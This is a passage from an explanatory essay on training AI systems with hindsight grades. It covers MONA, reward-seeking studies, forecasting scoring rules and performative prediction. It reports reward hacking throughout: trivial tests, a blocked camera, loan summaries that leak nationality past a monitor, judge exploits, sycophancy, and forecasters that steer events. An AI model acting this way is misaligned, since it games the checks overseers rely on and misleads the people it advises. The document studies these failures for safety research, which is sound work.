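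Shah's reply applies to hindsight evaluation because delaying the grade lengthens $T$, which is the grading horizon for a single finished answer. If a plan to take over the developer's records needs nine months, it earns no credit from a grade fixed after six months but might from one fixed after a year. A longer wait also exposes deceptions that would be discovered with time. The supplier's demand in the fourteenth month would expose the soothing reply, so a grade at fifteen months would catch what the grade at twelve months missed. Lengthening the horizon therefore discourages short-lived deception but makes room for slower plans. Which effect matters more depends on what the system can do between the output and the grade. A chatbot that only answers questions mostly can't carry out the slower plans, so the longer wait looks worthwhile. An agent with lasting access to the records might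 be able to, which weakens the case for waiting longer.

The period also has to end. A developer could give a provisional grade at once, so that training can continue, and revise it whenever new information arrives. This avoids the long wait, but without a final date there is no limit on how late a plan's effects can raise the grade. The period may grow for commercial reasons as well. One participant in the discussion with Byrnes expected that valuable tasks would come to depend on long-term memory and could push $T$ to a year, or even ten.

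### What training rewards and what a model comes to want

Byrnes replied to Shah that a system's plans can extend beyond the period its rewards cover. Byrnes's ten-year-old son, for example, has a thirty-year career plan. Byrnes was talking about a future kind of AI that learns much as a brain does, and was less confident that this holds for language models.

The premises at the start concern only what training rewards. A chatbot that learned the soothing reply might have picked up a habit of telling people not to worry about bills, or it might want satisfied customers or high grades. All three could produce the same reply, but they would lead to different behaviour if the chatbot gained access to the household's energy account. A chatbot with only the habit would probably do nothing new, while one that wanted high grades would have a reason to hide the bills itself.

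Researchers have begun to measure how much models seek high grades. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as adapting behaviour to beliefs about what the grader rewards. They train two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain style of code and the developer prefers the opposite, while the second copy's documents reverse these preferences. The difference in how often the two copies use the style indicates whether the model follows the grader's preference over the developer's. If the first copy used the style 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

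The researchers applied this method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, while the model's preferences between other authorities, such as users and the developer, changed much less. In tests where a model could finish a task only by breaking a promise, a late version's honesty also depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The documents described what graders reward but not when they grade, so the results don't directly show that a model would pursue a grade due in a year.

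Højmark and colleagues distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model may always skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering the grader, and a reward-seeker may behave well while it believes that good behaviour earns the reward. The soothing reply would count as reward hacking whatever the model wanted.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the reasons for expecting reward-seekers apply equally to models with related aims, such as having their actions reinforced or being deployed. A model that wanted to stay in use would care about an incident review that decided whether to replace it, even if the review was never used to calculate a reward.

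Carlsmith thinks that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode, whether developers use long episodes or short ones designed to encourage long-term planning. This is a reason for caution about grading outputs a year later, and also about having an overseer approve each step according to how useful they expect it to be over the next year.

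## How far a grade may depend on what really happened

A developer can use an overseer's unaided guess, a grade given a year later, or several options in between. These options differ in outcome dependence, which is how much a grade depends on what actually followed an output rather than on what an overseer expected. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind want to keep outcome dependence low. Their training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), combines a myopic objective with an overseer's advance judgement. Their paper also ranks six ways of forming that judgement and reports an experiment in which choosing the wrong one removed the method's protection.

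### How MONA scores a step

In MONA, training reinforces each step only for its own reward and for the overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later. If $s$ is the situation and $a$ a possible step, the agent learns to choose the step with the highest value of

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval.

The hypothetical coding agent earned an immediate reward of 0 for asking the user a question and 1 for guessing. Suppose an overseer expects asking to be worth 9 later and guessing 3, and these values are added to the immediate rewards. Asking then scores 9 and guessing 4, so even a myopic agent learns to ask. If the overseer wrongly believes that questions waste time and gives asking only 2, the agent learns to guess, no matter how well asking would have turned out.

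MONA requires only a small change to the training code. Farquhar and colleagues let the agent work through whole episodes, split each record into one-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward, and run an ordinary algorithm on the result. The splitting distinguishes MONA from most process supervision, which usually still credits each step with later rewards. With that crediting, an agent learns steps that look good and also lead to a high final reward, by a hack if necessary.

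Applying the path test proves that an ordinary agent choosing a step has a control incentive over every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has one only over the next state, the immediate reward and the approval. A MONA agent therefore gains nothing in training from setting up a hack for a later step to complete. It can still gain by misleading the overseer, for instance by persuading a human rater that a poor step will lead to good results.

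The theorem assumes that nothing after the step affects the approval, so it doesn't cover an overseer who waits to see what happens next.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. If the first step of a hack happens to earn a high score by itself, a myopic agent could take that step and then complete the hack by accident. Farquhar and colleagues think such accidents are much less dangerous than hacks that training actively searches for. They also construct an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91, so lengthening the horizon doesn't always raise the reward.

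### Doing better than the overseer

A method that relies on an overseer's judgement might seem unable to produce an agent better than the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove otherwise for one kind of approval. Let $V_e(s')$ be the total reward that an expert would go on to earn from the next situation $s'$, and set

$$r^A(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[V_e(s')\big].$$

The agent then chooses the step that would lead to the best result if the expert took over afterward. The expert's own next step is among the options, so the agent's choice is at least as good as the expert's. Since this holds in every situation, the agent's total reward is at least as high as the expert's.

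Suppose an expert programmer would get a reward of 10 by continuing as usual, and the agent finds a step from which the same programmer would get 12. The agent takes it and looks for another such improvement at the next step. It won't take a step that helps only when followed by moves the expert would never find, because $V_e$ measures the reward the expert would get from there. This makes AlphaGo's 37th move hard to reach. The proof also concerns measured reward, so if the measure is wrong, a higher total may not mean better work.

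### Easy tests and a blocked camera

In the test-writing experiment, ordinary training taught a model to pair easy tests with bad programs. Farquhar and colleagues found that, after about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model answered a list-sorting problem by writing the same test ten times. The list in that test was already sorted, and the model's program returned its input unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary model switched to programs that returned a constant.

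The overseer's advance judgement in this experiment deliberately did not account for how much of the problem the tests covered. MONA still worked, because writing correct tests is useful even if nobody rewards thoroughness. It would not have worked if the overseer had preferred trivial tests.

In the camera experiment, which allowed finer control, the agent moves on a four-by-four grid for up to 50 steps, earning 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and losing 0.01 per step. The experimenters also defined an ideal reward, in which the first box earns 1 and each further box loses 1. Ignoring the step penalty, blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes earns 2 by the measured reward and 0 by the ideal one. The experimenters calculated the approval from a policy that was optimal for the ideal reward, which is like having an overseer who knows exactly what the designer wanted.

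*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures from the data that the DeepMind group released. After ordinary training, the agent hacked the reward 91.5 percent of the time and behaved as intended 7.7 percent of the time. Under MONA, the agent never hacked the reward and behaved as intended 99.9 percent of the time.

An agent might not learn a hack only because it never tries it during training. To rule this out, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent stopped blocking the camera and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent learning from scratch.

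They also made the overseer worse by adding random noise to its approval. The agent then needed a longer optimization horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, it could perform well at some horizon without hacking. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes, the horizon could be longer before the hack appeared. Outside a grid world, a developer doesn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they have to guess cautiously.

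Results from a third environment were inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at low prices. Under ordinary training, the agents tried several forms of collusion but settled on competitive bidding, as they did under MONA. The researchers blame the complicated learning set-up.

### When a frozen model finished the task

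The experiment that bears most directly on hindsight evaluation concerns invented loan applications. A model first summarises an application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that income minus expenses indicates the rewarded decision 70 percent of the time and nationality indicates it every time. A rewarded decision earns 1 and any other costs 1, so without nationality the best possible average is

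$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4 .$$

With nationality it is 1. A second model reads each summary and penalises any reference to nationality.

Ordinary training produced a model that scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering a penalty. When the researchers changed only the nationalities on test applications, the model's performance collapsed, so its decisions depended on the information it was supposed to remove. The MONA model, which had received the same rewards, scored about 0.4, and changing the nationalities did not affect its score. In one run of ordinary training, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, rewarding references to nationality. The model still didn't mention nationality openly, so the penalty wasn't what had taught it to avoid doing so. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid such references before this training began.

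They then changed only the source of the approval. They gave the summary to a frozen model, which training no longer changes, instead of asking an overseer to judge it. The frozen model decided the loan, and the reward for its decision became the approval for the summary. This might look like a sensible compromise, since the objective is still myopic and the model in training can't coordinate with its later self.

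The reward hacking came back. The model learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to take nationality into account, and the decisions again changed when the nationalities were changed. The trained model's horizon was as short as before, but the approval made its reward depend on the result of the next step.

One could object that this is single-step hacking, because the model in training takes only one step. Another of the group's measurements shows how small the difference between single-step and multi-step hacking can be. The group compared how well the ordinarily trained model did when it made the loan decision itself and when a frozen model made it. Early in training there was little difference, so the hack hardly depended on coordination between the two steps. Later the model did much better with its own decisions, because it had learned a hack that needed both steps. Farquhar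 and colleagues call the early strategy single-step and the later one multi-step, although they describe the frozen-model result as a return of multi-step hacking.

A chatbot graded in hindsight is much like the summariser. It writes one reply, somebody else acts on it, and the result determines the grade. The household with the draughty house acts on the reply, as the frozen model did in the experiment. A frozen model is easier to exploit than real people, because it never changes and can be queried thousands of times during training. Using the forbidden information also earned a large reward in the loan data. The experiment therefore shows that outcome-based approval can undo MONA's protection, but not how often this would happen with ordinary advice.

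### Six ways of forming an approval

Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of forming the approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| What the overseer does | What the agent can gain by influencing |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this step | The overseer's opinion of the step |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | The overseer's opinion of the step and of what the agent will do next |
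| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | The predictor's forecast, even where it rests on a hack that the overseer wouldn't recognise |
| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality, and looks at the result | The overseer's later actions |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Anything that the simulator represents, including the agent's own later steps |
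| Has the agent finish the task in reality and calculates the approval from the final reward | Everything that an ordinary agent can gain by influencing |

Overseers who imagine finishing the task themselves can approve only of steps they would know how to use. This is very safe, but it wastes any abilities the agent has that the overseer lacks. Judging a plan is usually easier than devising one and carrying it out, so Farquhar and colleagues expect that predicting a step's usefulness will often be the best choice. They based approval on such predictions in their main experiments.

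A prediction market can be unsafe even though its price is only a forecast, which the overseer can read before anything has happened. Traders profit by predicting the reward correctly, whether or not the agent deserves it. In the loan task, a neutral summary should lead to an average reward of about 0.4. A trader who notices that a summary gives away the applicant's nationality can expect the reward to be close to 1 and will bid the price up. The overseer sees a high price, doesn't know the reason for it, and approves. Training then reinforces the hack before anyone has observed an outcome.

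More accurate traders would make this worse, which fits Ngo's argument that a good enough forecast restores the old incentives. Understanding why a step should work protects the overseer, and a price doesn't convey that understanding. A research team could explain its reasons, but the overseer would still have to trust the team to point out a hack rather than just predict that it will succeed.

An overseer who finishes the task doesn't need a forecast, and the agent gains nothing from a hack that the overseer would almost certainly not complete. But the agent can gain by nudging the overseer into completing a hack without realizing it, which is how the frozen model failed. If the agent finishes the task in a simulator, it can set up hacks and complete them itself, but only hacks that the simulator can represent. A perfect simulator would give nearly the same incentives as ordinary training.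 Calculating the approval from what the agent really achieved amounts to ordinary training.

This ranking is partly conjecture, because the experiments compared only an overseer's predictions, a frozen model's completion and ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues leave the rest of the comparison to future work.

### Where hindsight grades fall on the scale

The placement that follows is analysis, not a claim by either group of researchers.

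RLHS, the method of Liang and colleagues, comes closest to having the overseer finish the task in a simulator. In the main experiments, one model played both the customer and the grader, so the overseer almost literally finished the task. The assistant can therefore improve its grade by influencing what the customer does next. Advice is usually meant to have such influence, but it becomes a fault when the customer settles for an expensive dishwasher because the assistant concealed a cheaper one.

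RLHS is somewhat safer than its place on the scale suggests. The assistant has finished acting by the time the customer buys, so it can't set up a hack for itself. If the conversation is also kept out of the world model's prompt, the assistant can influence what the customer does about the simulated facts but not the facts themselves.

The heat-pump reply graded after a year belongs in the same row of the table, except that the real world replaces the simulator. The household follows the advice and then acts as the overseer. But if another copy of the chatbot talks to the household in March about an alarming bill, the same model has helped to finish the task, which makes the arrangement more like ordinary training.

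Some methods that sound like step-by-step approval also rank low on the scale. Math-Shepherd's grade for a step depends on how another model's completions turn out, so Farquhar and colleagues list it among the methods that MONA rules out.

### A learned overseer

Outside a grid world, MONA would have to rely on an imperfect overseer. Heath tested one in the camera environment by training two simple classifiers on records of the agent's moves. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the first estimate minus the second.

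None of the agents trained with learned approval showed the strong reward hacking seen with ordinary training. The best of them never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent with the ideal approval.

Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The best agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of the results come from a single run. Longer training might teach the agent the task, the hack, or both. The classifiers also had to learn from examples of hacks that somebody must have recognised, whereas MONA's main attraction is that it should work when the overseer can't recognise them. The pilot is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe and somewhat better evidence that it is hard to make useful. Heath proposes longer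 runs, and tests in which the approval comes from simulated outcomes.

### Flattery now or hidden plans later

Farquhar and colleagues describe RLHS as using hindsight to treat sycophancy, a single-step hack, and offer their frozen-model experiment as an example of how hindsight can fail. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they think it safer to rely on foresight and deal with single-step hacks by other means, such as scalable oversight, which covers methods that help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided.

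But MONA does not address sycophancy, as its developers acknowledge. For a chatbot that answers only once, MONA amounts to having an overseer grade the answer on reading it. In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, buyers advised by an assistant trained on such grades regretted their purchases far more often than buyers advised by one trained with hindsight. Hindsight training also made first impressions more informative. Buyers' ratings of the hindsight-trained assistant before they knew the outcome were correlated with how well their purchases served them, while the researchers found no significant correlation for the other assistant.

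The case for MONA in such settings depends on how good the "other means" are. Farquhar and colleagues write that every existing proposal for scalable oversight works only up to a point, and recent work with AI judges supports their caution. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains a model to check mathematical solutions without knowing the right answers, then uses its verdicts as rewards. In some versions, the model in training learned to append a different problem, which the judge graded instead of the real one, and so received full marks with almost no correct answers. When the score was the share of correct steps, another model learned to put its whole solution into a single step, so that one correct step scored 100 percent. Training with the best version of the judge beat training on known answers in competition mathematics, but the designers had to find each hack before they could prevent it.

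The problem persists in longer conversations. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a reward model scores each of a chatbot's replies to a simulated user, and training uses the average score. The chatbot exploited some of the same weaknesses as in single-reply training, such as the reward model's tendency to give higher scores to replies that stack several questions together. Adding penalties for these patterns as they appeared kept the chatbot's score high on a separate evaluation.

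Some developers take the opposite approach to MONA and tie the reward for each step more closely to the final result. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in reinforcement learning, gives the example of an agent that fills in web forms and gets a point for each completed field. The agent may keep filling in fields and never submit the form. The guide therefore advises rewarding intermediate steps only when the agent reaches the real goal. *OpenReward* (2025) does this for a model that searches for evidence before judging long answers. The model gets a reward for using tools only if its final judgement is correct. It searched too much when this condition was removed, and too little when only the final judgement was rewarded.

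Such a condition makes each step's reward depend on the real outcome, which is the least safe arrangement on the scale of Farquhar and colleagues. The two pieces of advice address different failures. Rewarding only success works when success is easy to verify, as with a submitted form. It doesn't protect against an agent that can make a failure look like a success. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) says that exploiting the reward through a series of intermediate actions may become more common as tasks get longer.

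Flattery is the larger risk for a chatbot that gives one piece of advice, and grading in hindsight addresses it. But the frozen-model result is a strong argument against outcome-based approval for an agent that works for weeks with access to files and accounts.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for 2025 systems. It lowers measured performance and gives up good strategies that no overseer foresees, and they thought developers could still catch most reward hacking by monitoring. They would make an exception for a safety property so important that even rare disguised failures are intolerable, if the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. They argue that ordinary training against a weak monitor leaves the failures it can't detect, much as a weak antibiotic leaves the strains it can't kill. They expected the case for MONA to strengthen as systems became more capable,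 especially if models seemed able to copy themselves. A developer who adopts MONA at that point must also keep each step too small to do unacceptable harm by itself, and nobody knows how small that is for a strongly superhuman system.

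## Forecasts graded after the event

A grade that depends entirely on what really happened is the least safe kind on Farquhar and colleagues' scale, but people have graded weather forecasts that way for decades. If a forecaster gives rain a 70 percent chance, the next day's weather determines the grade, however convincing the forecast sounded. The result is also much harder to dispute than a household's opinion of its heating advice, though it can be recorded wrongly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) notes that the prediction market Polymarket has settled some questions wrongly, and that an automated method of settling questions got 1 to 5 percent of them wrong.

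### Scores that reward honesty

The usual grade for a forecast is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. If the forecast is $q$, and $y$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

$$(q-y)^2 .$$

Lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, while someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 every time. If the event's real probability is $p$, the expected score is

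$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The second term measures how uncertain the event is, which an ordinary forecaster can't change. The first term is zero only when $q = p$, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper. Many natural-looking rules lack it. If the penalty were the plain distance between $q$ and $y$, an honest forecast of 0.7 would receive an average penalty of 0.42 and a forecast of 1 only 0.30, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

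Another strictly proper rule, the log score, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained copies of a model with different rules and tested them on 965 questions. The copy trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, while the copy trained on the log score had the best log score and was the best calibrated, meaning that its probabilities most closely matched how often the events happened.

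Calibration alone is a poor way to grade forecasts. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Giving each a 1 percent chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between them. A better-informed forecaster gives 10 percent to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5 percent to everyone else. This forecaster is worse calibrated, because 20 percent of the favourites win rather than 10 percent, but has a better total Brier score, at about 0.85 against 0.99 (lower is better).

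A forecaster gets the best score on average by reporting its honest probabilities. But if a developer tests many models and keeps the top scorer, a model that gambles can win. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster that treats an evenly balanced election as settled and bases all its other forecasts on the assumed result. Half the time, the assumption will be correct and the forecaster will score very well.

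### Training on settled questions

Turtel and colleagues' training on past events, described earlier, built on a study by much the same group, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. For each, they picked a random date while the market was open, gathered news headlines from before that date, and asked a 14-billion-parameter model for a probability. The reward was the negative Brier score. The model saw each question only once, in date order, because repeating questions taught it the answers.

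They later added 100,000 automatically generated questions and combined seven answers to each test question. This lowered the Brier score from 0.215 to 0.190 on 1,265 new questions. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, scored 0.202, and Polymarket's prices scored 0.151.

A proper score may not produce honest forecasts if the training algorithm distorts it. The standard algorithm in this study samples several answers to a question, compares each reward with the group's average, and divides by the spread of the group's rewards. Suppose that an event is 90 percent likely and the model tries forecasts of 0.9 and 1. When the event happens, the exaggerated forecast scores better by 0.01. When it doesn't, the exaggerated forecast scores worse by 0.19, so the honest forecast scores better on average. Dividing by the spread makes both differences the same size. The exaggerated forecast then gains nine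 times out of ten and loses the same amount once, so the algorithm favors exaggeration. After training with this algorithm, 39.3 percent of the model's forecasts were below 10 percent or above 90 percent. Without the division, the figure was 7.9 percent, although some answers then mixed Chinese and English.

In a 2026 study, Turtel and colleagues trained a model on 5,120 forecasting questions generated from news articles, grading its forecasts with the log score. A separate model, which never saw the forecasts, looked up the outcomes. On 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. Always answering 50 percent would score 0.25, and an untrained model seven times as large scored 0.211.

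In both studies, the researchers chose the evidence in advance. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, instead let the model search for its own during training, on 2,113 Polymarket questions. Training cut the model's calibration error by 31 percent and taught it to search less. On 265 new questions it scored 0.254 (lower is better), against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers present as a win over every leading model they tested. The margin is tiny, and always answering 50 percent would have scored better than both models. The researchers had excluded questions that market prices indicated were nearly settled, and had hidden the market price from the models. When models could see the price, they scored between 0.186 and 0.215, and the market scored 0.189.

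Open-ended questions, such as who will win an election, need a different reward. The model has to name a candidate and state its confidence. If its confidence is low, naming the right candidate hardly changes its Brier score. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) therefore added a point for a correct answer, which improved accuracy without worsening the Brier score.

### Replay and leaked answers

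Replaying old questions avoids the wait, but the main hazard is that the model may find the answers.

Sometimes a model can infer the answer from the question itself. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can work out that the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and the question has already been settled. Search engines can also reveal later events. When the researchers searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, they got many results about American politics, although the date became politically important only in 2021. Some pages carry the wrong date, and the search engine itself has learned from later events.

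Outcomes can also leak through the model's training data. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that data from after the forecast date can reveal an outcome even if the question never appears in it. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve this, because models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge is too recent.

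A leak inflates the score in a test, but it does more harm in training, because the algorithm reinforces whatever behaviour found the leak. A model could learn to look for leaked answers and then be useless on questions about next month, whose answers don't exist yet. Training in date order removes one kind of leak, in which an early question reveals the answer to a later one. But Paleka and colleagues point out that a model trained this way practises only short-range forecasts, because it has just learned the previous week's news.

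Strict filters can also leave a forecaster with outdated evidence. Afifi and colleagues block prediction-market sites, remove text dated after the forecast, and have another model check every search result. In one run, the agent had to estimate on June 11, 2026 the probability that Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filter rejected the pages it tried to open, so it relied on Trump's 2018 withdrawal from the nuclear deal and an article from August 2024. It answered 20 percent. No meeting took place, so the forecast received an excellent Brier score of 0.04 even though its evidence was badly outdated.

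Live questions avoid leaked answers, because nobody knows the answers yet. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question in Metaculus's summer 2026 comparison. The gap was not statistically significant, and it was down from about 20 points a year earlier. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains agents on a live stream of questions, so grading must again wait for the outcomes. It also loses a protection that replay provides, because a forecast made today might change an event next month but cannot change one from 2024.

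### When the forecast moves the event

A forecast that influences its own outcome is called performative. The theory of scoring rules usually assumes that forecasts can't do this. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper in which John McCarthy states the assumption explicitly.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high number withdraw their money. Suppose, with invented figures, that a published forecast of $q$ makes the real probability

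$$p = 0.2 + 0.6q .$$

Only a forecast of 0.5 is self-consistent, meaning that it is still correct after people have read it. The Brier score ranks the forecasts as follows:

| Published forecast $q$ | Real probability $p$ | Penalty for misstatement $(q-p)^2$ | Remaining uncertainty $p(1-p)$ | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
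| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The honest forecast scores worst. The forecaster can now reduce the remaining uncertainty by making a run either more or less likely, and this improves the score more than the misstatement lowers it. Announcing that a run is certain raises its probability to 80 percent, so the forecast overstates it by 20 points. Announcing that the bank is safe improves the score just as much, so the score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer that the bank survives.

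Weaker influence causes smaller distortions. If $p = 0.24 + 0.2q$, the self-consistent forecast is 0.3, with an expected score of 0.21. The best-scoring forecast is about 0.23, although the real probability is then about 0.29.

Choosing another proper rule doesn't remove the problem. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already shown that such rules can reward manipulation through yes-or-no forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations with a single self-consistent forecast in which some other forecast scores better. This can happen even when the event responds only weakly to the forecast. Leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent if the way the event responds is drawn at random from a suitably smooth range of possibilities.

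They also prove limits on the misstatement. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier score, it is at most half the strength of the influence. In the bank example, the limit is 0.3 and the actual misstatement is 0.2. If the strength of the influence has a known limit, a specially designed rule can make the misstatement arbitrarily small, but only by rewarding accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee arbitrarily small misstatements. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly generated influence, the best-scoring forecast was off by 0.10 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the stated and real probabilities.

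### What retraining settles on

A forecaster that seeks the best score would announce 0 or 1 in the bank example, but one that simply learns from past results would converge on 0.5, the honest answer, even though it gets the worst score. Suppose the newspaper starts by publishing 0.9 for many similar banks, and 74 percent of them suffer runs. Next time it publishes 0.74, and 64 percent suffer runs. It then publishes 0.64, and its forecasts keep moving toward 0.5.

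Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the general theory. Let $\theta$ stand for a model's settings, $D(\theta)$ for the data that appear once people act on its predictions, and $\ell$ for the loss on one case. The performative risk is

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big].$$

Because $\theta$ appears twice, a model can lower its risk by predicting better or by changing the data. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest risk when each model is evaluated on the data it produces. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have lower risk on the data that the stable model produces. In the bank example, 0 and 1 are optimal and 0.5 is stable.

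Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models lie close together, at a distance that depends on how strongly the data respond. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which the response is strong enough for retraining to converge on the model with the highest risk, as it does for the bank.

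That is the better result for depositors who want to know the real danger, even though it sounds like a failure. Oesterheld and colleagues recommend such training methods, which hold the outcome fixed while adjusting the forecast, because these methods lead to honest forecasts without favouring one outcome over another.

Honest forecasting can still lead to very different outcomes. In one version of the bank story, forecasts of a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a run would each prove accurate once published. A newspaper that started at 55 percent and repeatedly retrained its model would drift down to 10, while one that started at 65 would drift up to 90. Both would end up with accurate forecasts, but one bank in ten would suffer a run in the first case and nine in ten in the second. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves a more general result, that predictors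 can actively shape events even when no efficient test can tell their predictions from the truth.

### How the training algorithm reveals an incentive

Whether a forecaster learns to exploit its influence therefore depends partly on the training algorithm. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this directly in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learner's own behaviour causes in the data it encounters. The researchers call an incentive to cause such a shift "hidden" if the learner doesn't act on it.

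One of their tests is the experiment Carlsmith describes, with smaller stakes. At each step the agent could defect for half a unit of reward immediately or cooperate for a whole unit at the next step. The basic myopic algorithm defected, as expected.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each learner was as myopic as before, but many populations learned to cooperate, especially large ones with frequent replacement. Learners that cooperated tended to have cooperated on the previous step too, so their scores included the benefits of that earlier cooperation when the algorithm compared them. Q-learning failed for a similar reason without any population, and kept cooperating in three of five runs. It estimates the average reward for each action, and because the agent usually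 repeated its last action, the reward was mostly 0 when it cooperated and −½ when it defected.

In the other test, a learner had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best guess for both was zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one made the other easier to predict at the next step. Population-based training often produced learners that exploited this, while ordinary training did not. In a simulated news service, population-based training also produced more accurate predictions of what users would click, partly by changing users' interests and driving some users away. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that they couldn't benefit from their own earlier actions, largely prevented this behavior in the two simple tests but not in the news service.

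These learners were tiny, and the researchers built in the opportunities, but the same kind of selection could occur with large models. A company might train its forecasters only on old questions but keep whichever has the best record on live questions each quarter. If readers react to the forecasts, this selection would favour forecasters that make events more certain, even though training never rewarded this.

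Later experiments with people suggest that such reactions are realistic. In one experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people repeatedly played a game in which an AI system predicted whether they would take one box or two. When the system always predicted two, people changed their behaviour and its accuracy rose. When it always predicted one, its accuracy stayed about the same. Nobody had trained the system to influence the players, but a developer who picked the more accurate policy would have picked the one that changed their behaviour.

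### Whether the forecast can reach the event

Grading a forecast by its outcome is harmless in this respect if the forecast can't affect the event. This is true of forecasts of rain, forecasts on replayed questions, and forecasts that nobody reads before the event. But a published forecast of a bank run can affect the event, and so can almost any advice.

A forecaster may also be able to influence the outcome through its other powers. A sealed forecast of a share price has no effect on the market, but an agent that also controls a trading account could move the price towards its forecast.

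A model can also meet the condition throughout training and fail it later. Turtel and colleagues' 2026 study did not test what happens when a deployed model's forecasts affect events. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) warns that a model trained only on historical data could still start to steer events once it learns that it can. On old questions, a model that reports its actual estimate gives the same answers as one that picks the forecast with the best expected score, and the two would differ only once people began to act on their forecasts.

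## Whose later judgement should count

No event settles whether advice about a boiler was good in the way that the weather settles a forecast of rain, so someone has to judge it. Hindsight evaluation usually relies on the user to do this, but the advice may have changed the user by the time they give the grade.

### Three ways a judge can change

During the year, the household may learn more, come to want different things, or grow attached to the chatbot. Any of these can change the grade, and the grade alone doesn't show which of them did.

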